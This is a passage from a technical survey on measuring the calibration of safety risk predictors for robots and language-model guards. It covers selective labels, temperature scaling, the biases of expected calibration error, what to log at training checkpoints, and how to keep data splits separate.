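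Doctors have long had the same problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to 1983 work on "verification bias", which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease. Machine-learning researchers call such partly labeled data "selective labels".

How far missing outcomes distort the curve depends on why they are missing. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model and hid some of the outcomes in different ways. When the model's inputs determined the chance of seeing an outcome, the measured share of positive cases the model caught changed from 75% to 63% or 85%. Calibration estimates were wrong when the outcome itself affected whether it was visible. A robot could have this problem if collisions sometimes destroy the log. If half of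 all collisions do, a true collision risk of 30% will appear as about 18%.

That simulation generously assumed that the model was right for every input. A predictor that is right only on average can also look miscalibrated when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the next checkpoint's 120 pairs predicted at 10% include 80 fast moves near a person and 40 others, with the same risks as before. The observed frequency rises from 10% to 16.25%, although the predictor and the danger of each kind of action haven't changed. Separate curves for the two kinds of action would not change.

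Developers can let a random share of blocked actions through and give them more weight. Corbin and colleagues propose the same remedy for hospital alerts that discourage unnecessary laboratory tests. They considered estimating how often clinicians ignore the alerts, but that probably depends on facts about the patient that aren't recorded. A random number generator avoids this problem because its probabilities are known exactly. Weighting doesn't make up for a small sample, however. If the system lets through a tenth of the 30 actions with a predicted risk of 80%, the curve has only three pairs at that point, and two violations among them give an interval of 21% to 94% for the violation rate.

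In a simulator, developers can try the missing actions directly. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the complete state of a simulated robot and its policy at many moments, then ran 128,340 alternative continuations. Before trusting these continuations, the team checked that a restored run reproduced the original when all randomness was switched off. Any team using this method needs that check, because an incomplete saved state would produce outcomes for a slightly different situation.

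The results also show how much the outcome can depend on the chosen action. In one set of 66 failed attempts at a task, 14 included a saved moment from which simply continuing had a good chance of success. That number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery move.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) uses simulated runs to label proposed actions, including ones that a filter would refuse, by whether a backup controller can recover afterward. A curve based on these labels measures something different from one based on what the ordinary policy does next, so the two shouldn't share a plot.

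Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, asked seven models to predict whether a language-model agent's actions would be risky, and checked the predictions against what the agent did next in recorded runs. These recordings can't show what would have happened after a different action. At the longest horizon, the models also predicted whether the sixth action would be risky, not whether any of the first six would be. If each action had an independent 5% risk, the sixth would have a 5% chance of being risky, while the chance that at least one of the six was risky would be 26%.

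### Temperature scaling in a robot's collision predictor

Zhong, Liu and Wang, whose collision rates appeared earlier, work at Guangdong Bifang Intelligent Control Technology. In August 2026 they reported on a system that evaluates 16 candidate actions at a time. A model predicts the consequences of each candidate over two seconds, including the probability of a collision. The system ranks the candidates by these predictions, and a separate filter removes any that violate its fixed rules.

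They tested it in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in which the simulator records every contact. They used 70% of the data for training and 15% each for calibration and testing. The calibration data served to choose T, the constant in temperature scaling:

z = ln[q/(1 − q)], and q′ = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T))

Here q is the original prediction and q′ is the corrected one. A value of T above 1 moves every prediction towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence, and a value below 1 moves predictions away from 50%. Developers usually choose the T that gives the best log score on the calibration data.

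Temperature scaling adjusts every output with the same constant, so it can't correct every kind of error. In the running example, the best constant is about 1.18, which changes outputs of 1%, 10%, 30% and 80% to 2%, 13%, 33% and 76%. The 1% output becomes correct and the 30% and 80% outputs improve a little, but the 10% output, the only one that was already correct, becomes wrong. The log score still improves from 0.1787 to 0.1745, though replacing each output with its observed frequency would bring it to 0.1713. The advantage of temperature scaling is that it needs little data, since it has only one number to fit.

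Zhong and colleagues report results for 1,000 examples from one training run, 11.4% of which were collisions. They measured the ECE with 15 equal-count bins of about 67 examples each. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 7.2 to 5.2 percentage points and the Brier score from 0.093 to 0.079. Predicting 11.4% for every example would have given a Brier score of 0.101, so the original predictions improved on that baseline by only 8%, and the scaled ones by 22%.

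Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of predictions, so the 0.014 drop in the Brier score must come entirely from the reliability term. The root-mean-square gap before scaling was therefore at least √0.014, or about 12 percentage points. The reported average gap was only 7.2 points, so either a few bins had much larger errors than the rest or errors of opposite sign cancelled out within bins. A plot with finer bins at high predicted risks could show which.

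A version trained without the part of the objective that rewards calibration had an average ECE of 14 points over three training runs, compared with 4 for the full version. The two versions ranked collisions above safe actions about equally well.

Their main safety measure was the false-negative rate, the share of collisions that the predictor failed to flag. It was 14% for the full system and 21% for a simpler predictor built on an existing video model. The researchers say they set each method's threshold to catch 90% of collisions in validation data, so every method should miss about 10% in similar test data. Yet the table gives a rate of 88% for random predictions. Unless this discrepancy is explained, the improvement from 21% to 14% is weak evidence that the full system detects more collisions. It would be more informative to compare false alarms when each method catches the same share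 of collisions.

In the full robot tests, the complete system scored seven points higher in task success than the version with the filter but no learned ranking, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.014). It scored three points higher than the version with ranking but no filter, which was not significant (p ≈ 0.29). Removing the calibration part of the training objective lowered task success by two points, which could be chance in a test of 600 episodes. The experiment therefore shows a clear gain in calibration but doesn't establish that this gain made the robot better at its tasks.

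## How far can expected calibration error be trusted?

The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces a reliability curve to one number. It is the average gap between the curve and the diagonal, where each bin counts in proportion to the pairs it holds:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |o_b − q_b|

Here N is the total number of pairs, n_b is the number in bin b, o_b is the observed frequency of violations in that bin and q_b is its average predicted risk. An equivalent method is to find the difference between predicted and actual violations in each bin, add up the differences without their signs, and divide by N. For the running example:

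| Predicted risk | Predicted violations | Actual violations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 24 | 18 | 6 |

The differences add up to 19, so the ECE is 19/1,000, or 0.019. If an analyst merges the two highest bins, the merged bin has 39 predicted violations and 38 actual ones. The underestimate at 0.30 nearly cancels the overestimate at 0.80, so the ECE falls to 0.009. With an ECE limit of 0.01, the same predictions fail with four bins and pass with three.

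This can happen without anyone merging bins on purpose. Ten equal-width bins separate the groups at 0.30 and 0.80 and give an expected calibration error of 0.019. Ten equal-count bins put the two groups together and can give 0.009.

### From yes-or-no outcomes to neural networks

The name "expected calibration error" (ECE) comes from *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015), which used the measure to compare methods for correcting a classifier's probabilities. The paper used ten bins and yes-or-no outcomes. In one simulation, a classifier was right 99% of the time but had an ECE of 0.14.

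Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used ECE as their main measure and found that larger image classifiers tended to be less well calibrated, even when they were more accurate. During one network's training, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log score got worse. The most accurate checkpoint may not be the best calibrated.

Guo and colleagues also changed the binned quantity to the model's confidence in its chosen answer, which they compared with how often that answer was right. Predicted risks of 0.05 and 0.95 would then share a bin, because they count as 95% confidence in "no violation" and in "violation" respectively. Liu and colleagues and Lek and colleagues also compare confidence with accuracy in their figures for guard models. Huang and colleagues put the predicted risk itself into ten equal-width bins, so their ECE is not comparable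 with one based on confidence. On one model and data set, they report an ECE of 0.025 for their guard and 0.098 for the strongest alternative.

### Errors that cancel

On a given set of pairs, merging bins can lower the ECE but never raise it. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) construct, for any choice of bins, a case where the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. In each bin, the model greatly underestimates the probability for half of the cases and overestimates it for the other half, so the errors cancel.

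They also found hidden errors in a real image classifier whose probabilities they had already corrected. With 15 bins, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high. (They measured the root-mean-square gap, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.)

Pooling different conditions has the same effect as merging bins. The warehouse robot had collisions after 1% of pairs at night and 30% by day. A predictor that always output 0.155 would have an ECE of zero on a pool with equal numbers of pairs from each shift, but 0.145 on either shift alone. The cancer-screening study *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* avoids this problem by calculating the ECE separately for each held-out part of its data and averaging the results.

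### Errors that come from chance

More bins reduce cancellation but add noise. Suppose a bin holds 50 pairs, each with a predicted and true risk of 10%. The observed frequency has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/50), or 4.2 percentage points. On a bell curve, the average distance from the centre is about 0.8 standard errors, so for a perfectly calibrated bin:

Expected gap ≈ 0.8 · √[q(1 − q)/n]

With q = 0.1 and n = 50, this is about 3.4 percentage points. Because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, these chance gaps don't cancel when averaged across bins. A perfectly calibrated predictor would have an ECE of about 0.034 on a test with 20 such bins, and about 0.017 with five bins of 200 pairs.

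Even if all four outputs in the running example were exactly right, chance would produce an average ECE of about 0.009, and the ECE would exceed a limit of 0.01 in about a third of tests. The measured 0.019 is only about twice the average for a perfect predictor.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias by simulating outcomes for models whose true calibration they knew. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. As a risk predictor improves during training, its measured ECE can therefore level off while its true calibration error is still falling. Testing a later checkpoint on more examples could also lower measured ECE without any change in the predictor.

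Small calibration errors take a lot of data to detect. In a simulation by Roelofs and colleagues, reliably detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500 examples, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable.

No choice of bins solves both problems for every predictor. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) prove in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that no method can estimate the true error accurately in every case, however large the sample, without assuming something about the data. The usual assumption is that real risk changes gradually as predicted risk changes. This is plausible for most risk predictors, but the test data alone can't confirm it.

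### A lower ECE can mean a worse predictor

A predictor that outputs the base rate of 0.066 for every pair has an ECE of zero, so it scores better than the running example's predictor. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* points out that ECE is not a proper score, because it measures only calibration and not how well the predictions separate the cases.

A forecaster can get a better expected calibration error (ECE) by withholding information. Suppose the true risks of the four groups are 2%, 10%, 40% and 60%, and a forecaster knows them. Reporting these risks gives an expected ECE of about 0.011 on 1,000 new pairs, because chance makes the observed rate in each of the four bins differ from the forecast. Reporting the average risk of 6.6% every time gives only about 0.005, because all the pairs fall in one large bin, which has less noise. Developers who choose checkpoints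 by ECE alone may select the less informative predictor. The Brier and log scores don't have this problem, so they are better for choosing between predictors.

### Rare violations

Suppose a predictor gives a risk of 1% to five actions that are certain to cause a collision, and is exactly right about 995 others. Even if the five had their own bin, they would add only about 0.005 to the ECE. A predictor that always output zero would have an ECE equal to the violation rate, so at a rate of 0.1% its ECE would fall well below a limit of 0.01.

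The gap that chance creates between predicted risk and the observed violation rate shrinks as violations become rarer. In bins of the same size, the expected gap is about a third as large at a true risk of 1% as at 10%. ECE may therefore fall during training because the policy has become safer, even if the predictor hasn't improved.

The absolute value also hides the direction of the errors. Suppose another predictor output 0.03, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40 for the four groups in the running example. Its ECE would also be 0.019, but every error would be in the opposite direction. Overestimates and underestimates have very different consequences if the system blocks actions above a certain predicted risk.

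### Keeping the direction and the size of the errors

The simplest remedy is to report the signed gap for each bin, which is the observed frequency minus the average prediction. A positive gap means the predictor underestimated the risk. In the running example, the gaps are +1, 0, +10 and −20 percentage points. Weighted by bin size, the underestimates add up to 0.013 and the overestimates to 0.006. The ECE is the sum of these two totals, and their difference, 0.007, is how much the overall violation rate exceeded the average prediction.

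Two other signed measures need no bins. The cancer-screening study fits a straight line relating the log-odds of the outcome to the log-odds of the prediction, and reports its slope. It also reports the constant shift in log-odds that would make the average prediction match the overall rate. Perfect calibration gives a slope of 1 and a shift of 0. In the running example, the slope is about 0.78, so the predictions are too extreme, and the shift is about +0.2, so violations were more common overall than predicted. However, a straight line can miss an error that affects only part of the range.

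The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst error may matter more than the average. In the running example, the MCE is 0.20, but merging the top two bins lowers it to 0.0125. The MCE is also very sensitive to small bins. If a bin contains a single pair with a predicted risk of 0.10, and a violation follows, the MCE is at least 0.90. Developers should therefore set a minimum bin size and publish the number of pairs in the bin with the largest gap.

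A third option is to measure calibration only where errors could change a decision. For a blocking rule, an error does this only if the threshold lies between the predicted and the real risk. If the threshold is 0.35, the error at 0.30 matters, because the system allows actions whose observed risk is 0.40. The errors at 0.01 and 0.80 don't change what the system does, yet both contribute more to the ECE.

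If developers haven't settled on a threshold but expect it to be between 5% and 50%, they can calculate the ECE from the 170 pairs with predictions in that range. The result is 5/170, or 0.029, and all of it comes from underestimated risk. They also need to check the pairs outside the range, because an action with a predicted risk of 1% could have a real risk of 60%. In the running example, the upper end of the 95% interval for the lowest group is 3.2%, so the group's average risk is probably below 5%.

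### Correcting the noise

One way to reduce the upward bias is to estimate how much of each gap is due to chance and subtract it. This is easiest with squared gaps:

Corrected squared error = Σ (n_b/N) · [(o_b − q_b)² − o_b(1 − o_b)/(n_b − 1)]

The first part is the reliability term of the Brier score, which is 0.0018 in the running example. The correction lowers it to 0.0012, so about a third of the apparent squared error was probably noise. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the number of bins for the corrected estimator, and linearly for the uncorrected one.

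The ordinary ECE uses absolute gaps, which have no equally simple correction. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a simulation method. An analyst simulates many repeat tests, finds how far their average ECE exceeds the original ECE, and subtracts the excess from the original. According to the review, tests for miscalibration that use the uncorrected estimate will reject well-calibrated models too often.

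Roelofs and colleagues propose letting the data determine the number of bins. Their method starts with two equal-count bins and adds more until the observed frequency no longer rises from each bin to the next, then uses the last number of bins for which it did. They compared this method with the usual 15 equal-width bins as a way to choose among three corrections to the probabilities of ten image classifiers. The new method identified the best correction for seven classifiers and the usual method did so for three, although the researchers had to estimate which correction was best.

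Chatterjee and Barber measure calibration without choosing bins. They sort the examples by predicted probability, calculate each error as outcome minus prediction, multiply each error by the next one, and average the products. If the predictor is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average zero. If examples with a predicted risk of 30% have a true risk of 40%, their errors average 0.10 and the products average 0.01, the square of the gap between true and predicted risk.

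They tested this measure on four models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. It was closer than the binned estimates to a reference value estimated from 50,000 reviews. Ten fixed bins worked well for only two of the four models. One bin for every 20 reviews gave estimates that were too high at every sample size. For a perfectly calibrated predictor whose outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their formula gives a squared error of 1/120 with these bins, a typical gap of 9 percentage points.

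Removing bias still leaves random error. If the observed frequencies in the running example were the true risks, the average product would be about 0.0018. With 1,000 pairs, the measurement would vary by about 0.0027 by chance, so it would often fail to detect the miscalibration.

### Distance from calibration

Other researchers object to ECE itself, even with unlimited data, because a tiny change in the predictions can change it greatly. Suppose a predictor outputs 0.50 for every pair and half of the pairs lead to violations. Its ECE is zero. A retrained version outputs 0.501 for the pairs that lead to violations and 0.499 for the others. Its exact ECE is 0.499, although no prediction moved by more than 0.001. Ten equal-width bins also give 0.499, because the bin edge at 0.5 separates the two values. Fifteen equal-width bins give zero, because both values fall in the middle bin.

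*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes a different standard, the smallest average change that would make the predictions perfectly calibrated. In the example, that distance is at most 0.001. Gopalan and Hu note that it is continuous, so small changes in the predictions change it only slightly.

Nobody can calculate this distance exactly from predictions and outcomes alone, but the smooth calibration error approximates it. An analyst gives each error a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on the prediction, choosing the weights to maximize the average weighted error. With no other restriction, the result is the ECE, as *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) points out. The smooth calibration error also requires the weights to change no faster than the predictions, so 0.499 and 0.501 must have almost the same weight. In that example, the smooth error is about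 0.0005. In the running example it is about 0.010, because the weights can't move from one extreme to the other between the underestimate at 0.30 and the overestimate at 0.80.

*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) describes smooth calibration error as essentially the best available approximation of the true distance from calibration, but it is still rough. In the worst case, the true distance could be around the square root of the estimate, so an estimate of 0.01 could mean a true distance of about 0.1. Smooth calibration error also gives a few dangerous pairs as little weight as ECE does.

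### Which estimators hold up

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) give the most useful recent comparison of calibration error estimators in *V-ECE*. They took the predictions of 176 yes-or-no classifiers on 22 data sets. To know each classifier's true calibration error, they trained a separate model on its predictions and the real outcomes, treated that model's probabilities as the truth, and drew new outcomes from them. They then ran 17 estimators on test sets of about 950 to 9,600 examples.

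The V-ECE estimator learns a correction from four fifths of the test examples and applies it to the remaining fifth, repeating this until it has covered every example. The correction only has to show whether each prediction is too low or too high. V-ECE records the outcome minus the prediction when the prediction is judged too low, and the prediction minus the outcome when it is judged too high. The average of these values equals the true ECE if every judgment is right, and is lower on average if some are wrong.

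The table gives results for five estimators. The "average error" is the total error of the estimates as a share of the total true ECE. The last column shows how well each estimator ranked the eight classifiers on each data set, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Estimator | Median estimate ÷ true ECE | Estimates too high | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 34% | 0.79 |
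| 15 equal-count bins | 1.21 | 75% | 28% | 0.71 |
| Smooth ECE | 1.43 | 87% | 37% | 0.78 |
| Kernel ECE | 2.20 | 97% | 88% | 0.59 |
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% | 22% | 0.66 |

The common method, with 15 equal-width bins, overestimated ECE in nearly nine out of ten tests. Equal-count bins did better, as Roelofs and colleagues also found. Smooth ECE did poorly here partly because its designers meant it to track the distance from calibration, not ordinary ECE. For the squared error, the corrected formula given earlier had a median ratio of 0.97 and overestimated in 45% of tests, so it had very little bias.

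V-ECE had the smallest average error of the five estimators, and a simpler version that fits only three numbers did slightly better and ran in a few milliseconds. However, both tend to underestimate calibration error, and an underestimate is less cautious than an overestimate when developers want to show that a predictor's calibration error is below a limit. The usual binned estimate isn't a safe upper bound either, since errors can cancel within its bins.

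These results come from ordinary classifiers on tabular data, not from safety critics. The median true error was only 0.012, and Berta and colleagues note that all the estimators are least accurate when the true error is small. A well-calibrated risk predictor with few violations would also have a small true error, so the same problem would apply.

### Why developers should still log ECE

The usual binned ECE overestimated the true value in most tests, but it was among the best estimators for ranking models. It identified the best-calibrated of the eight classifiers 59% of the time, compared with 32% for V-ECE and 12.5% for a random choice. Berta and colleagues explain that an overestimate shared by all the models doesn't change their order.

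ECE is also easy to understand. A value of 0.019 means that predicted and observed risk differ by an average of 1.9 percentage points across the bins. ECE is therefore worth logging at every checkpoint if developers fix the bins in advance and use the same number of pairs each time.

Even then, checkpoints are harder to compare than the classifiers in that test, which made predictions for the same examples. Each new policy produces different state–action pairs, so the amount of noise in the ECE changes too. Developers can estimate this noise by simulating outcomes from the predicted probabilities, as if every prediction were right, and calculating the ECE of the simulated data. Averaging a thousand repetitions gives the ECE to expect from a perfectly calibrated predictor on those pairs. For the running example this average is about 0.009, and logging it beside the measured 0.019 lets readers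 see how much chance could contribute.

A continuous score like ECE is not enough for a pass-or-fail decision, because someone still has to choose a limit, as Valentin (2026) points out in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*.

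## What should be recorded at each checkpoint, and on which data?

Developers can calculate every measure in the previous sections from one table with a row for each state–action pair. They should save that table at every checkpoint, along with a short summary for the people who follow the training run.

### A row for each pair

For the warehouse robot, a row might look like this:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
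|---|---|---|
| Episode, step and seed | Episode 412, step 37, seed 90412 | Grouping steps by episode, repeating the run |
| State reference | Saved state 412-37, layout 18, day shift | Restoring the state, comparing conditions |
| Proposed and executed action | Forward at 1.2 m/s, both | Matching the outcome to the right action |
| Raw and recalibrated risk | 0.22 and 0.30 | Separating the predictor's errors from the correction's |
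| Policy and predictor versions | Policy 60, predictor 60, correction 3 | Knowing whose risk the number describes |
| Horizon | 50 steps | Defining the predicted event |
| Filter decision | Allowed, threshold 0.50 | Finding missing outcomes |
| Outcome | Collision after 18 steps, contact sensor | Labeling the pair |
| Censoring flag | No, the collision ended the episode | Excluding unknown outcomes |
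| Split | Final test | Keeping this pair out of training |

The outcome field holds the number of steps before the violation, because recording only a 1 would limit later analysis to a single horizon. With a value of 18, this pair counts as a violation within 25 steps but not within 10. For a discounted critic, the same value gives an outcome of γ^18. Ju and colleagues build their critic's training labels from these step counts.

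The row also records the source of the outcome. *Calibration-risk routing for controlled world-model adaptation* (2026) trains a policy partly on steps imagined by a learned model of the environment. Violation labels on real steps come from the real environment, while those on imagined steps come from applying the same rule to the model's predicted state. If the model mispredicts where the robot ends up, the label may be wrong too, so analysts need to be able to separate real steps from imagined ones.

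Logs from a deployed system often lack some of these fields. NEXUS, the monitor that checks an agent's planned tool calls, saves each plan's identifier, the chosen intervention, a justification, the broken rules, the risk score and the timing. An engineer can use this entry to explain why NEXUS stopped a plan, but would also need the outcome to check calibration.

Raw rows matter because developers cannot reconstruct them from a summary. If developers learn that the contact sensor missed light collisions, they can use the rows to correct the affected outcomes and recalculate every score. If they had saved only an ECE of 0.019, they would have to rerun the episodes to do this, or to try different bins or a new clipping limit. At 200 bytes each, 1,000 rows from each of 200 checkpoints take up about 40 megabytes. Saved states can be much larger, but a deterministic simulator can rebuild them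 from the seed and the list of actions.

### A summary for each checkpoint

A script can produce the summary from the rows:

| Measure | What to save with it |
|---|---|
| Violation rates per step and per episode, filter on and off | Counts and 95% intervals |
| Brier score and log score | The base-rate predictor's scores on the same pairs, the clipping limit |
| Reliability bins | Edges, pairs, average prediction and violations for each bin |
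| ECE | Signed gaps, and the ECE that chance alone would produce |
| Results by group and by stressor (a deliberate change to the test conditions) | Pairs and violations in each group |
| Reward or task success | Number of episodes |
| Intervention rate, the share of actions that the filter blocked | The blocking threshold |
| Training settings | Steps so far, code version, penalty for violations |

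The last row is easy to forget. *Calibration-risk routing for controlled world-model adaptation* keeps the penalty for a violation at zero for the first half of online training, then raises it steadily to 10. If the violation rate fell after the halfway point, someone unaware of this schedule might credit the policy's growing experience, but the penalty would be the more likely cause.

### Why one final measurement is not enough

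A final violation rate can miss short periods of danger. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots a rolling violation rate and finds brief bursts of violations when the agent meets unfamiliar conditions. *CSPO* (2026) measures how often the cost exceeds its limit after the first 30% of training, and how long the policy then takes to get back under it. Both measures require data from more than one checkpoint. In Tomilin and colleagues' tests, a method called P3O had the highest average learning efficiency, but on the humanoid's speed-limit task its cost averaged more than twice the permitted amount over training.

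Calibration can also get better and then worse within one run. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). Its ECE was lowest at epoch 60 and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Its confidence gradually became very high on images where low confidence had been appropriate at epoch 60. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a language model, Llama3-8B, on science questions. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) also used CIFAR-10, but found that ECE rose and then fell. The final ECE alone wouldn't distinguish these two runs or show that an earlier checkpoint was better calibrated.

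### Reinforcement learning and overconfidence

Most of the evidence on how training changes calibration comes from language models' confidence in their own answers, not from safety critics. The evidence is still relevant to safety because many guards are language models.

After its initial training, a language model usually gets further training of one or more kinds. In supervised fine-tuning it learns to reproduce the correct answers to example questions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it writes its own answers and gets a reward for each one that an automatic check finds correct. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in a study from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), compared the two. They trained three sizes of the model Qwen3 on 500 examples per task. One task was to label prompts as safe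 or unsafe, and they took the probability of the final "safe" or "unsafe" token as the model's confidence. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models, in percentage points:

| Training | Errors, 1.7B | ECE, 1.7B | Errors, 8B | ECE, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 16.2 | 18.2 | 17.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.3 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| RLVR | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
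| RLVR with a calibration term | 11.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 7.1 |

After RLVR, the ECE is almost the same as the error rate, which suggests nearly 100% confidence in every answer, as with Llama-Guard 4. RLVR lowered the smaller model's ECE from 16.2 to 12.2, but only because the model made fewer mistakes, and its confidence was as uninformative as before.

The models already had this overconfidence before RLVR, so RLVR did not cause it. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question from the models before RLVR, and on the safety task at least 94% of the final tokens had a probability above 0.99. RLVR strengthens answers that earn a reward, and these samples contained almost no cautious answers to strengthen. When the model's reasoning was replaced with reasoning for the opposite label, the model switched labels at least 92% of the time, still with near-total confidence. The final token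 apparently repeats the conclusion of the reasoning and carries little information about whether that reasoning is right. Their calibration term addresses this directly by pushing the probabilities of the possible labels towards equality when an answer is wrong.

One weakness of this comparison is that the fine-tuned models gave their label immediately, while the RLVR models reasoned first, so the reasoning may explain part of the difference. Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *CATTO*. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on examples that included written reasoning, and its ECE was 25.8 points on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions. Yaldiz and colleagues fine-tuned a model of the same size without reasoning and got 8.8 on the same benchmark. The two teams' methods differed in other ways too, but their results show that supervised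 fine-tuning doesn't guarantee good calibration.

Parikh and colleagues found that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, raised the ECE on four of five data sets, though by at most 1.6 points. With their calibration term, CATTO, the ECE was 2.2 to 7.6 points lower than with DPO alone, but still between 15 and 26 points. CATTO penalizes the absolute difference between confidence and estimated correctness. As with the improper scores described earlier, for any fixed estimate other than one half, this penalty is smallest at a confidence of 0 or 1. The formula therefore gives no assurance that the improvement seen in these experiments will recur elsewhere.

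On harder questions, RLVR can make overconfidence worse. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked Qwen3-8B on problems from a mathematics competition. During training, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its ECE that comes from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper reports this part separately because rising accuracy alone can lower the ordinary ECE.

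The closest parallel to a safety critic is the confidence probe in Wang, Zuo and colleagues' *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026). The probe is a small network that reads the language model's internal state partway through a solution and estimates the chance of a correct final answer. Like Huang and colleagues' ProbGuard, the probe learns from repeated runs that start partway through. The team's method, RLCM, also rewards the language model when the probe is more confident at promising points in a solution than at unpromising ones, and updates the probe during training so that it keeps up with the model. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

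| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Part from overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.3% | 0.101 | 0.066 |
| RLVR | 62.1% | 0.130 | 0.065 |
| RLCM | 61.8% | 0.091 | 0.036 |

On average, RLVR increased the ECE here by making the probe more underconfident, while the part from overconfidence hardly changed. However, RLVR made the probe more overconfident on the two hardest benchmarks and more underconfident on an easier one.

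### Old predictors and new policies

Developers may be tempted to check a predictor once and keep using it as the policy changes. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested this with saved copies of the language model Olmo 3 7B. They trained one confidence estimator on a copy from 10% of the way through the model's initial training and another on the final copy, then tried each estimator on both. The scores are AUCs, the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one:

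| Estimator trained on | Tested at 10% | Tested at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% copy | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Final copy | 0.671 | 0.885 |

The two estimators look almost equally good on the final copy, but one is much worse on the early copy. Because a good result at one checkpoint is weak evidence about another, each row needs both version numbers. The older estimator still worked on the newer model, which is encouraging because that is the direction developers need, but AUC measures only ranking, not calibration.

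An outdated predictor can also score well because most cases haven't changed. An earlier copy's confidence values, reused for later copies, still had an AUC of about 0.83 to 0.85. On questions that one copy answered correctly and the other did not, the reused values were no better than guessing. Developers of a risk predictor can run a similar check by restoring the same states, repeating the same actions with two policies, and looking separately at the pairs whose outcomes changed.

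This requires a fixed set of saved states as well as new episodes, because each policy reaches different situations. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the same problem for language models, which attempt far more questions after RLVR. It therefore compares ECE only on questions that the model attempted both before and after RLVR. If calibration gets worse in new episodes but not on the fixed set, the robot has probably started to visit situations that the predictor handles badly.

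### Keeping the data apart

Developers need data for four purposes, and each purpose needs its own split:

1. training the predictor;
2. fitting the recalibration, such as the constant in temperature scaling;
3. choosing the blocking threshold and the best checkpoint;
4. measuring the final result.

A predictor usually looks better on its training data than on new data. If developers recalibrate it on that training data, they will see little of its overconfidence and correct too little. A threshold can also look better than it is on the data developers used to choose it, because it may suit that data by chance.

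Dividing the pairs at random is not enough, because a predictor could still do well on the test pairs by memorizing individual collisions. Two consecutive steps of an episode show almost the same scene and usually have the same outcome. If developers put a random 70% of all pairs into training, there is a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) that the step just before or after a test pair from the middle of an episode is in the training data.

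All the data from an episode should therefore stay in the same split. If the claim is about new buildings, all episodes from the same building should also stay in one split. Seeds matter because two simulated episodes with the same seed may start identically. For a language-model agent, near-copies are tasks that differ only in a name or a file path. Many safety critics learn from stored past experience, which must never include test episodes.

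### NEXUS as a worked example

Hossain and colleagues released the data, code and random seeds for NEXUS in 2026, so its splits are unusually easy to examine. The monitor's risk score comes from a logistic regression on nine features of a plan, such as its length and whether any step is irreversible. The paper lists these splits:

| Purpose | Plans |
|---|---|
| Fitting the risk model | 240 |
| Fitting the recalibration | 60 |
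| Choosing thresholds | 63 |
| Final test | 128 |

The splits serve separate purposes, as they should, but their sizes add up to 491 and the benchmark has only 428 plans. The two fitting sets and the final test already account for all 428, so the 63 plans used to choose thresholds must also belong to one of those sets. The paper describes a 70/15/15 division, which would leave about 64 plans each for choosing thresholds and for testing. The final test has 128 plans, twice that number, so it probably includes the threshold plans.

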